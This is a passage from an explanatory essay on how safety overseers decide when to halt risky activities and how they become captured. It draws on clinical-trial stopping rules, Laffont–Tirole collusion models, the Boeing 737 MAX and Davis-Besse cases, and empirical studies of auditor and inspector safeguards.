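Medical researchers have also had to decide when to stop a running trial. Since the early 1960s, some trials have had a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who review the results as they accumulate. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that the committee is often the only group that can see which treatment is doing better. The sponsor, the company or institution running the trial, sets up the committee, but the committee should be independent of the sponsor.

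Checking results often protects patients, but it also produces false alarms. If a treatment has no effect, a single test at the 5% level will wrongly find a difference in 5% of trials. If the committee runs the same test five times at equal intervals and stops at the first positive result, it will be wrong in about 14% of trials, because each test can produce a false positive. The rate would be 23% if the tests were independent, but it is lower because each test includes all the earlier data. In simulations, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false-alarm rates above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four.

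Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter limit every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a limit that starts out very strict and relaxes as data accumulate. As *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out, their rule stops the trial when the standardised difference between the groups exceeds c/√I. Here I is the amount of information collected so far, and c is a constant chosen to give the desired overall error rate. For five equally spaced looks, the significance levels needed to stop are roughly:

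| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| **False alarms over the whole trial** | **14%** | **5%** | **5%** |

*A randomized clinical trial of unfractioned heparin for treatment of sepsis* describes a trial that used a modified O'Brien–Fleming rule, with significance limits of 0.06%, 1.51% and 4.71% over three looks at the data. Correcting for repeated looks adds little to the maximum sample size. In the A/B-testing simulations, one early look raised it from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on the grounds for stopping.

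Any officer who checks the same noisy data every week against the same limit will also eventually halt something harmless. But the O'Brien–Fleming limits suit claims of benefit better than signs of harm. They require near-certainty at the first look, which is reasonable before announcing that a drug works. If patients on the drug seem to be dying faster, though, p × L × e may exceed C long before the evidence reaches that standard.

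A committee that sees only the harms may also stop a drug that is saving more people than it hurts, so the FDA wants it to see the benefits too. Cytel, which sells statistical services for trials, says in *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* (2025) that committees often get the benefit figures only on request. When a committee asks for them, the sponsor can tell from the request that the committee is worried.

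These committees can usually only recommend that a trial continue, change or stop, and the sponsor makes the final decision, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery notes in *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* (2024). In one trial aimed at preventing premature births, described in *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, the final decision belonged to the trial's steering group. A sponsor can therefore overrule a justified alarm as well as a false one. In draft guidance, the FDA asks sponsors to tell it about every safety-related recommendation, which would make it harder to ignore one quietly. The trial-services company Advarra still described the guidance as a draft in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (July 2026).

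### Remedies for over-caution

One objection to a veto, now familiar from arguments about AI releases, is that it keeps useful products from people who need them. There are several possible answers to this objection, but each can also weaken the officer.

A hold can expire unless the officer renews it, as a field officer's order does off Newfoundland after 72 hours. Similarly, before 1962 a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the FDA had not rejected it within 60 days, or 180 at most. But the people who want to proceed also control the information, so they can supply it slowly and wait for the hold to lapse. Kelsey got round the 60-day limit by repeatedly finding the thalidomide application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. A deadline is safer if the countdown starts only once the officer has the data he asked for.

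An officer who must give written reasons has to state what he fears and how likely he thinks it is. If he records his estimates of p, L, e and C, other people can challenge each one, and after a hundred halts they can check whether the events he rated at 5% were dangerous about 5% of the time. But requiring numbers favours hazards that are easy to quantify. Boisjoly could not quantify his worry about the cold O-rings, and a rule that required a figure before any halt would have helped the managers who wanted to launch. In an emergency, the officer should be able to halt the event before writing down his reasons.

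Appeals can correct an unreasonable officer, but they need to be very accurate. The strict officer in the second example makes 9 justified halts and 99 false ones, at a total cost of 199. If an appeal panel instantly reversed every false halt but also reversed one justified halt, the total would still be 200. If it reversed a fifth of all halts regardless of merit, the total would rise to about 359. Appeals are also one-sided, because companies appeal against halts, while the people a wrong approval would hurt seldom know there was anything to appeal. Keeping the halt in force during the appeal at least prevents harm before the panel decides.

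Spreading the decision among more people stops a single reviewer from blocking a whole class of drugs. The FDA did this with advisory committees, and according to Seidman, one official admitted that part of the purpose was "broadening responsibility". But when everyone shares the responsibility, no one person has to answer for a wrong approval or a wrong rejection. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest a more limited role for outsiders, in which patients and others advise on how bad each type of error is and FDA officials still decide on each drug. A safety officer could likewise take the value of L from a body that includes the people at risk, and judge p himself.

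Wardell wanted fewer all-or-nothing decisions. He favoured releasing some drugs earlier, with close monitoring and more control over how doctors used them. An officer can similarly allow a slower or smaller version of an activity. This only works if problems show up while they are still small, before they cause an accident.

Organisations can also review halts as routinely as they review accidents. Reviewers would sample both halted events and events that went ahead, and find out what they can about whether each was dangerous. They should add up the harm from unnecessary halts and from missed dangers, since judging officers only by the share of their halts that were justified would make the lenient officer look better. The reviewers also need to have no stake in the schedule. If project managers do the reviewing, the officer will soon learn which halts bring criticism and may stop making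 them.

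## How safety officers are captured

An officer who stops making justified halts because project managers complain about them is becoming captured. Letting nearly everything through doesn't prove capture, because the officer may be right about the risks, badly informed or overworked.

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people see capture behind almost any failure of regulation. They reserve the word for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

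- state what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry wanted this change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Showing that a firm had a motive or benefited isn't enough to prove capture. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only shows what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted.

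The public interest is the hardest part of a capture claim to establish. Engstrom (2013) notes that any such claim depends on a difficult guess about what a regulator serving the public would have done. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging regulators against the statutes Congress has passed. For a safety officer, the equivalent is a limit written before the event, such as the cap on expected casualties from a rocket launch. If the officer approves something that exceeds the limit, critics don't need a theory of the public interest. The number of halts an officer orders is a poor substitute for such a limit, since a lenient officer can look more accurate than a better one.

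Capture also comes in degrees. A regulator under weak capture still serves the public better than having no regulator, but under strong capture the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced it. Early writers on capture worried mainly about firms that used regulation to keep out competitors. Safety oversight is more exposed to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced.

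An officer whose mistakes always favour the firm may be uninformed or overworked rather than captured. An officer who knows only what the firm tells him will err in its favour, because the firm chooses what to leave out. An overworked officer will too, if work goes ahead whenever he fails to object.

### Routes of influence

Bribery is the most obvious way to capture a safety officer, but probably one of the least common. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version 1991) gives more weight to the hope of a future job with the firm or its lawyers. It quotes a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that a military officer who controlled contractors too firmly might damage his chances of a second career. Nobody has to propose a deal, because the officer can see where his predecessors went. According to *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*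 (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023), firms may also treat jobs and bribes as substitutes, so blocking one could encourage the other.

A firm can also influence an officer by controlling what information he receives. It may withhold a test result, or send so much technical material that he has no time to check it. Even an officer who is loyal to the public may then repeat the firm's analysis. Outside evaluators of AI models face the same danger.

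Capture through a shared outlook is harder to detect. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. In one experiment he cites, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, people offered more money to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, though the labels were effectively random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank regulator replied "No, I'm one of you" when an executive mistook the regulator for one of the visitors.

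The experiments took place outside regulatory agencies, and Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that a shared outlook decided a policy. Carpenter and Moss would also count a shared outlook as capture only if the industry set out to create it. An officer may come to think like the engineers just from working near them for a long time, without anyone intending it.

An organisation can appoint an officer who already agrees with it, so that it doesn't have to change anyone's mind. That officer's decisions never shift, so an investigator looking for capture would have to compare them with a written standard or with the previous officer's decisions.

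Finally, a firm can go over the officer's head, and his superiors may then override him even if he is as strict as ever. Laffont and Tirole describe companies that support a few key politicians, who then pressure the agency. A threat may work as well as a favour, because an agency that expects a hostile hearing or a smaller budget has a reason to avoid a conflict.

### What it would take to keep an officer honest

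*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published 1986) presents a simple model of how an overseer comes to side with the people he oversees. A factory owner hires a supervisor to check a sample of a worker's output for faults. If the supervisor and the worker can't secretly reward each other, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed salary and get the truth, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. If they can, the supervisor reports fewer faults than he found, and they share the benefit. In the model's extreme case, the owner learns nothing and might as well not employ a supervisor.

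The hidden reward is usually a favour rather than cash, which would be easy to recognise as a bribe. Workers can reward a foreman by causing no trouble on the shop floor, and a defence contractor can give an official a job and claim to have hired him for his talent.

Laffont and Tirole applied this reasoning to regulation. In their model an agency sometimes finds evidence that a firm's costs are low. It can hide the evidence from Congress but cannot invent any, and if it hides it, the firm keeps extra profit. Passing the agency a benefit worth $1 costs the firm more than $1, say $(1 + λ). The extra cost, λ, reflects the legal risk, the fact that officials would rather have money than the same amount spent on entertaining them, and the official's reluctance to betray the public. The agency reports truthfully if

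R ≥ k × D, where k = 1 / (1 + λ)

Here R is how much more the agency gets for reporting than for staying silent, D is what the firm gains from the agency's silence, and k is the share of the firm's spending that reaches the agency as a benefit.

For a safety officer, the hidden evidence is a hazard and D is what a halt would cost the firm. Suppose a halt would cost $50 million and k is 0.1, meaning the firm spends $10 to give the officer something worth $1. The firm can then offer him up to $5 million to stay quiet, so the reward for reporting must be at least that large. If he earns $200,000 a year, that is 25 years' salary for one report. *Corporations and regulators*, another mathematical treatment of capture, attributes this imbalance to scale, because the gains from influencing an officer grow with the industry while the cost of influencing him does not.

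Fear of discovery can replace some of the reward. If the officer would lose $2 million in future earnings and puts the chance of discovery at one in five, his expected loss from silence is $400,000. With k at 0.1, that loss would keep him honest only when a halt costs the firm less than $4 million.

An officer with a strong conscience has a very low k, and at k = 0.001 the $5 million falls to $50,000, so the calculation doesn't imply that most officers would take a bribe. It does show that no plausible salary will secure an officer's honesty in a large decision. Unless the organisation changes something else, it is relying on his character. The small number of officers convicted of taking bribes isn't reassuring either. Laffont and Tirole call visible attempts at collusion the "tip of the iceberg", because organisations already distort their rules to prevent the rest.

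The inequality leaves three ways to protect an officer without paying him millions.

An organisation can **lower k** by restricting gifts and later jobs. Tirole adds short postings, outside auditors and impersonal rules that leave the supervisor no discretion. All of these have drawbacks, since an officer who moves on every two years knows less about the hardware, and a rigid rule may not cover a new hazard. The reduction also has to be large. For the $400,000 deterrent to work against a $50 million halt, k would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.008. Nor is k constant. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 1998) presents a later model in which the cost of collusion depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervision is and how much the supervisor dislikes risk. A safeguard that works for small decisions may therefore fail for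 a large one.

**Lower D.** Laffont and Tirole's main remedy is for Congress to reduce what the firm can gain from hidden information, and accept that the firm will have less incentive to cut its costs. A safety equivalent would be a contract with no penalty for a safety delay, or a review early enough that a halt costs $2 million instead of $50 million. At k = 0.1 the officer then needs only $200,000, less than the loss he already expects from being caught.

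If any one of n people can reveal the hazard, the firm has to win over all of them, so each needs a reward of only k × D / n, or $500,000 with ten people. This smaller reward is enough only if the firm has to win over each person separately. If all ten share a manager who sets their pay, the firm may need to influence only that manager.

### Boeing and its delegates

The roughly 1,500 people at Boeing who could have revealed a hazard to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, were all Boeing employees. The FAA must certify that a new aircraft design meets its safety rules, and it has long delegated part of this work to manufacturers' employees. Under the present system, Organization Designation Authorization, the company runs a unit of its own staff who approve designs and tests on the FAA's behalf. Before Boeing received this authority in 2009, the FAA appointed these delegates, and they dealt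 directly with FAA engineers. Afterwards Boeing selected and managed them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the unit.

The FAA has a sound reason to delegate this work, because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else and the agency couldn't easily hire 1,500 people of the same quality. But the arrangement let Boeing, which had an aircraft to sell, control the delegates' pay and careers.

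The aircraft was the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. What Boeing had to do to make MCAS safe depended on how it classified a malfunction:

| Category of failure | Typical effect | How often it may occur |
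|---|---|---|
| Major | Crew has significantly more work and less margin for error | About once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people aboard | About once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | About once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". That rating allowed MCAS to act on a single sensor, a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It also allowed Boeing to skip the more detailed failure analysis required for worse categories. If Boeing had rated the malfunction "catastrophic", the rules would have prohibited a design that depended on one vane.

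The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the malfunction and correct it. Federal guidelines allowed four seconds, but Business Jet Traveler reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator. Boeing did not disclose the result, which the rules permitted. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but left the category unchanged. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA had paid MCAS little attention because Boeing presented it as a modification of an existing system.

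A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people aboard the two planes. On both flights, false readings from one vane made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

At least one delegate had seen the weakness and asked colleagues in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes delegates who raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegates, 39% reported perceiving undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not measure whether delegates gave way to pressure. But any delegate who took a concern to the FAA would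 have been disclosing something his own employer had not.

Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required MAX pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so one FAA decision about training was worth at least $150 million to Boeing. At k = 0.1, an official would need a $15 million reward for honesty to pay. There is no evidence that Boeing paid anyone at the FAA, and it had cheaper ways to get the decision it wanted.

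### Capture, ignorance or overwork at the FAA

Ignorance explains the FAA's approval of MCAS better than "regulatory capture", which the House committee's Democratic staff blamed in the committee's report for the agency's weak oversight. The FAA could not weigh a simulator test that it had never seen. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training, although a jury acquitted one of them in 2022. Still, the delegates were supposed to find out such things for the FAA, so its ignorance came partly from letting Boeing manage them.

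Other decisions look more like capture. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that the FAA sometimes ruled in Boeing's favour after its own inspectors recommended otherwise. In one case, unrelated to either crash, FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against fragments from a burst engine, but their managers accepted Boeing's objections. If the specialists were right about what the rules required, that case has all three of Carpenter and Moss's elements of capture.

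The decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash is harder to judge. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency had told pilots how to respond to a malfunction, and it let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. The FAA knew about MCAS by then, so this decision is harder to attribute to ignorance. FAA officials could argue that, with pilots warned, the risk over a few months was a small part of the lifetime figure. Nobody has shown that the FAA kept the aircraft flying because of Boeing's influence rather than that judgement.

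Overwork contributed, since 45 people could not check much of what 1,500 approved, but the office was small by choice. Manufacturers had lobbied for years for more delegation, and Congress expanded it by law in October 2018, a few weeks before the Lion Air crash. Carpenter and Moss are more reluctant to call such a change capture when an elected legislature makes it than when an agency does.

### Delegation after the crashes

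According to a July letter from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), the FAA had opened two investigations into possible violations in Boeing's delegation programme. That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new delegate and give delegates a contact on its staff, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. It also cannot delegate work on certain critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The Act addresses selection, isolation and the four-second assumption, but delegates still work for the manufacturer.

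An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit, giving managers fewer opportunities to interfere with delegates or punish them. Some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and whom to lay off first.

The FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years in May 2025. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA had taken that task from Boeing in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787.

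### Davis-Besse: the order that staff drafted and dropped

In 2001, a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy was running Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. That year, engineers at another plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape through the hole. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse shut down to refuel in the spring.

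NRC staff decided that the plant might be hazardous and drafted an order to close it by December 31, 2001. They then accepted a compromise that let it run until February 16, 2002. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critique by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, quotes the staff as saying they had reached this view after "considerable deliberation and increased management attention".

In March 2002 workers found a cavity in the reactor's lid. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the pressure. The lining held and nobody was hurt. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called the discovery the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

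According to ENR, the NRC's independent inspector general reported in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks in large part because they were concerned about what an earlier shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. He also found that the agency had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant. Its legal standard instead allowed a plant to run only with reasonable assurance that it was safe.

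The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the inspector general's report on behalf of all five commissioners. In his reply, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), he called the delay "slight". He accepted one of the report's five findings in part and described the others as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The agency published the letter with a point-by-point rebuttal. It later also complained to the GAO that the GAO's draft report lacked balance.

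Safety officers may normally consider the cost of stopping, but a 1987 court ruling bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from considering costs when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires.

The GAO's findings also help to establish what the public interest required. The GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so staff borrowed guidance for changing a plant's licence and did not always follow it. The GAO considered the staff's risk estimate too low, yet even that estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted. Allowing the plant to run was therefore lenient by the NRC's own standard, even without hindsight about the cavity.

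### What the NRC knew

The NRC did not treat the case as an emergency because its staff did not know about the hole. An agency official said in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that staff had considered only the cracked nozzles, and would have closed the plant immediately if they had known. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

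But the NRC had missed a chance to find out for itself when the plant shut down to refuel in April 2000, because boric acid deposits were already visible on the lid. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) refers to a memorandum in which the NRC acknowledged that its work during that shutdown showed an "institutional failure". Overwork may partly explain this, because an NRC task force found that the regional office responsible for Davis-Besse had been short of staff.

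In 2007 the NRC learned that consultants for FirstEnergy had concluded that the large cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, nobody could have seen it in April 2000, which could excuse the inspectors. However, FirstEnergy had commissioned the work for a dispute with its insurer, and the conclusion contradicted the company's own earlier findings.

Staff knew about the danger from cracks and had concluded that it justified closing the plant, but they changed their minds and dropped the order after long discussion among senior people. Neither the speed of the corrosion nor a shortage of inspectors explains that reversal. If the inspector general was right about their motive, the regulator clearly put a company's finances ahead of its own safety standard. Even so, this single decision does not prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which requires a repeated pattern.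 FirstEnergy wanted the delay and argued for it, as any company may. Its false statements are stronger evidence of intent, though it would have had less need to lie to a regulator it had captured.

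## Which safeguards against capture have been measured

The Davis-Besse investigators had to infer a regulator's motives from a single decision. Testing a safeguard requires many decisions by the same kind of overseer and an independent way to tell which were right. Researchers had both in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a second team could measure pollution from the same chimney or drain a few days after the auditor.

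### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. But in interviews, both auditors and plant representatives said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

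Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others had new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
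- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, nearly twice the average price under the old system;
- engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more than the others.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For dust and soot from boilers, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures for this pollutant fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

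Under the new rules, the rate of false reports was about 80% lower, at roughly 5% of readings. Better auditors do not explain the difference, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new rules. An organisation that replaces a lenient safety officer may therefore get the same decisions from his successor if it lets the project choose and pay him.

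About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary) lower at plants under the new rules than at those in the comparison group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, since capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

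The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a reading was slightly over. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a plant had reason to expect someone would act on them.

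The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus for accuracy was added a year later, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The evidence for the surprise checks is weaker. Auditors under the old system became more accurate when the colleges had recently checked one of their plants.

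Duflo and her colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an auditor whom nobody checked could have taken the money and reported as before. They also argue that the changes reinforce one another. A reputation for leniency still brings in work if plants choose their auditors, even when those auditors face checks. And a plant that cannot choose its auditor can still pay for a false reading if nobody checks the readings. The old three-year limit supports this argument, because it forced plants to change auditors but let them choose the next one, and the false reports continued.

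Duflo and colleagues estimate the new system's cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, though they call both figures tentative. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the checkers might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors. About three in ten plants filed no report each year under either system, and the new rules did not address this.

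### Two examiners for the same bank

State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks. The law fixes the rotation, so neither group can choose which banks it inspects or when. Both apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failing). Comparing their ratings therefore shows how much a bank's rating depends on who assigns it.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared federal and state bank examiners. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 of banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better. Examiners visited each bank every 12 or 18 months. The abstract of the published version reports that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly offset this by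 upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported more bad loans when a federal examiner was in charge.

Later events suggest that the federal examiners' tougher ratings were also more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues found that the more lenient state examiners had been with a bank, relative to federal ones, the more likely the bank was to get into severe difficulty later. An early version of the work, Agarwal and colleagues (2012), also reported more bank failures in the more lenient states. Leniency may not have caused all of these failures, because a weak local economy could both lead a state examiner to be lenient with a bank and cause the bank to fail.

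The 2012 version of the paper suggested that capture by the industry might explain some of the differences between states. The 2013 version instead attributed the leniency to state regulators' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. It found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

Alternating state and federal examiners revealed their disagreement but did not settle it, because a state examiner could reverse a federal downgrade at the next visit. According to the 2012 version, such inconsistency can delay corrective action. Under a one-way rule like the one suggested for event categories, the state examiner would need federal agreement to reverse a downgrade.

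### When the same inspector comes back

Large brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers and found that audit teams recorded fewer violations if they had visited the supplier before, or if the supplier paid for the audit instead of the brand. Teams with less experience or training also recorded fewer, as did all-male teams.

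These are counts of the violations that auditors recorded, and the actual number at each factory is unknown. Suppliers may have fixed some problems before a team returned. Still, auditors with more auditing experience tended to record more violations, while those who had visited the site before tended to record fewer. If the pattern holds for safety officers, an organisation should keep them in the profession for a long time but move them between projects.

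*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared FDA inspectors' verdicts on medical device plants with the plants' later product recalls. The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a news release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Ball explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) that an inspector's first visit to a plant predicted later recalls very well, but repeat visits predicted them much less well. The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever the inspector had concluded. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* puts the increase at 21% for the second inspection by the same person and 57% for the third.

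The third-visit figure is based on only 171 visits, compared with 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, according to the appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* The study was also not a randomised trial. If the FDA tended to send inspectors back to plants they already knew to be troubled, recalls would be more common after repeat visits even if the inspectors were as strict as ever. That would less easily explain why the inspectors' verdicts became less informative. The paper estimates that rotating inspectors would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, but this is a projection from past data, not the result of trying rotation.

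### Rotation at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) resident inspectors work at the same nuclear plant every day and live nearby. When the programme began in 1978, Congress and the NRC worried that such close contact would make inspectors less objective, so the NRC limited each posting to three years. It raised the limit to five years in 1981, seven in 1997 and ten in September 2025.

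The reasons were mainly staffing and money. In 1981 high mortgage rates made it expensive to move house, and the NRC later estimated that a move cost an inspector about $7,700 on average. The change to seven years was partly a budget cut, and the agency expected it to save $1.75 million. In June 2025, shortly before his dismissal, Commissioner Christopher Hanson voted for the ten-year limit, arguing in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) that compulsory moves made the posts hard to fill.

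Rotation also loses knowledge, though the five-year limit may not be the main reason. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, reported that junior resident inspectors had been at their current plants for an average of 1.4 years, down from 1.8 in 1994. If they had all served the full five years and started at evenly spaced times, the average would have been about 2.5 years. In one year, 39 of roughly 175 resident inspectors left the programme, some for promotion or other agency posts. Most of the knowledge therefore seems to have been lost when inspectors left before reaching the limit, although the prospect of a forced move may have encouraged some of them to go.

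Nobody in this long argument seems to have relied on a measurement of objectivity. Callan credited the five-year limit with helping inspectors to stay objective, but cited only "past experience". The GAO had recommended in 1983 that the NRC find another way to protect objectivity, and keep the power to move individual inspectors when necessary. The NRC compared itself with other agencies and found that none was concerned about its employees' objectivity, though this is poor evidence that there is no problem. It also found that the most similar agency, which oversees defence nuclear sites, had dropped its own limits.

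NRC OIG (2025), a report by the agency's inspector general, describes how the seven-year limit weakened before the NRC replaced it. In 2024 the agency adopted guidance that allowed exceptions, but it did not withdraw earlier guidance that treated seven years as a firm maximum. The inspector general warned that the inconsistency could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC resolved it by keeping the more flexible version. Its staff then recommended a ten-year limit, concluding that the agency had enough other safeguards to detect any loss of objectivity.

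Some of those safeguards are modest, such as the NRC inspection manual's requirement that each resident inspector spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. In 2025 the NRC gave itself its worst rating, red, on its measure of inspectors' objectivity through varied experience, and attributed this to the government shutdown. In 2026 it also made inspections by visiting regional teams smaller and less frequent, so fewer outsiders will examine each plant while the resident inspectors stay longer.

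The commissioners asked for an assessment of the ten-year limit, but *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the memorandum recording their decision, says the assessment should cover recruitment and retention. The NRC could also test objectivity fairly cheaply by comparing what resident inspectors report in their second and ninth years with what a visiting team finds at the same plant.

### What each safeguard costs and what supports it

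| Safeguard | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The overseer has to learn an unfamiliar site, and the best expert may not get the job | Gujarat trial, as part of the package |
| Payment from a common fund | Somebody has to set the fees and collect the money | Gujarat trial, as part of the package; auditors paid by suppliers also recorded fewer violations |
| Repeat checks | A second measurement, and eventually someone to watch the checkers | Gujarat trial, with weak evidence of a separate effect |
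| Rotation | Lost knowledge, moving costs and vacancies | Observational studies of supplier factories and device plants; not enough by itself in Gujarat |
| Two independent reviewers | Twice the work, and conflicting verdicts | Bank study shows that reviewers differ, not that using two prevents failures |
| Publication of halts and overrides | Disclosure of confidential details, and an incentive to avoid halts that might look foolish | Argument only; none of these studies tested it |
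| Limits on later employment | Fewer good applicants | Argument only; the bank study found no sign that hopes of a job caused leniency |

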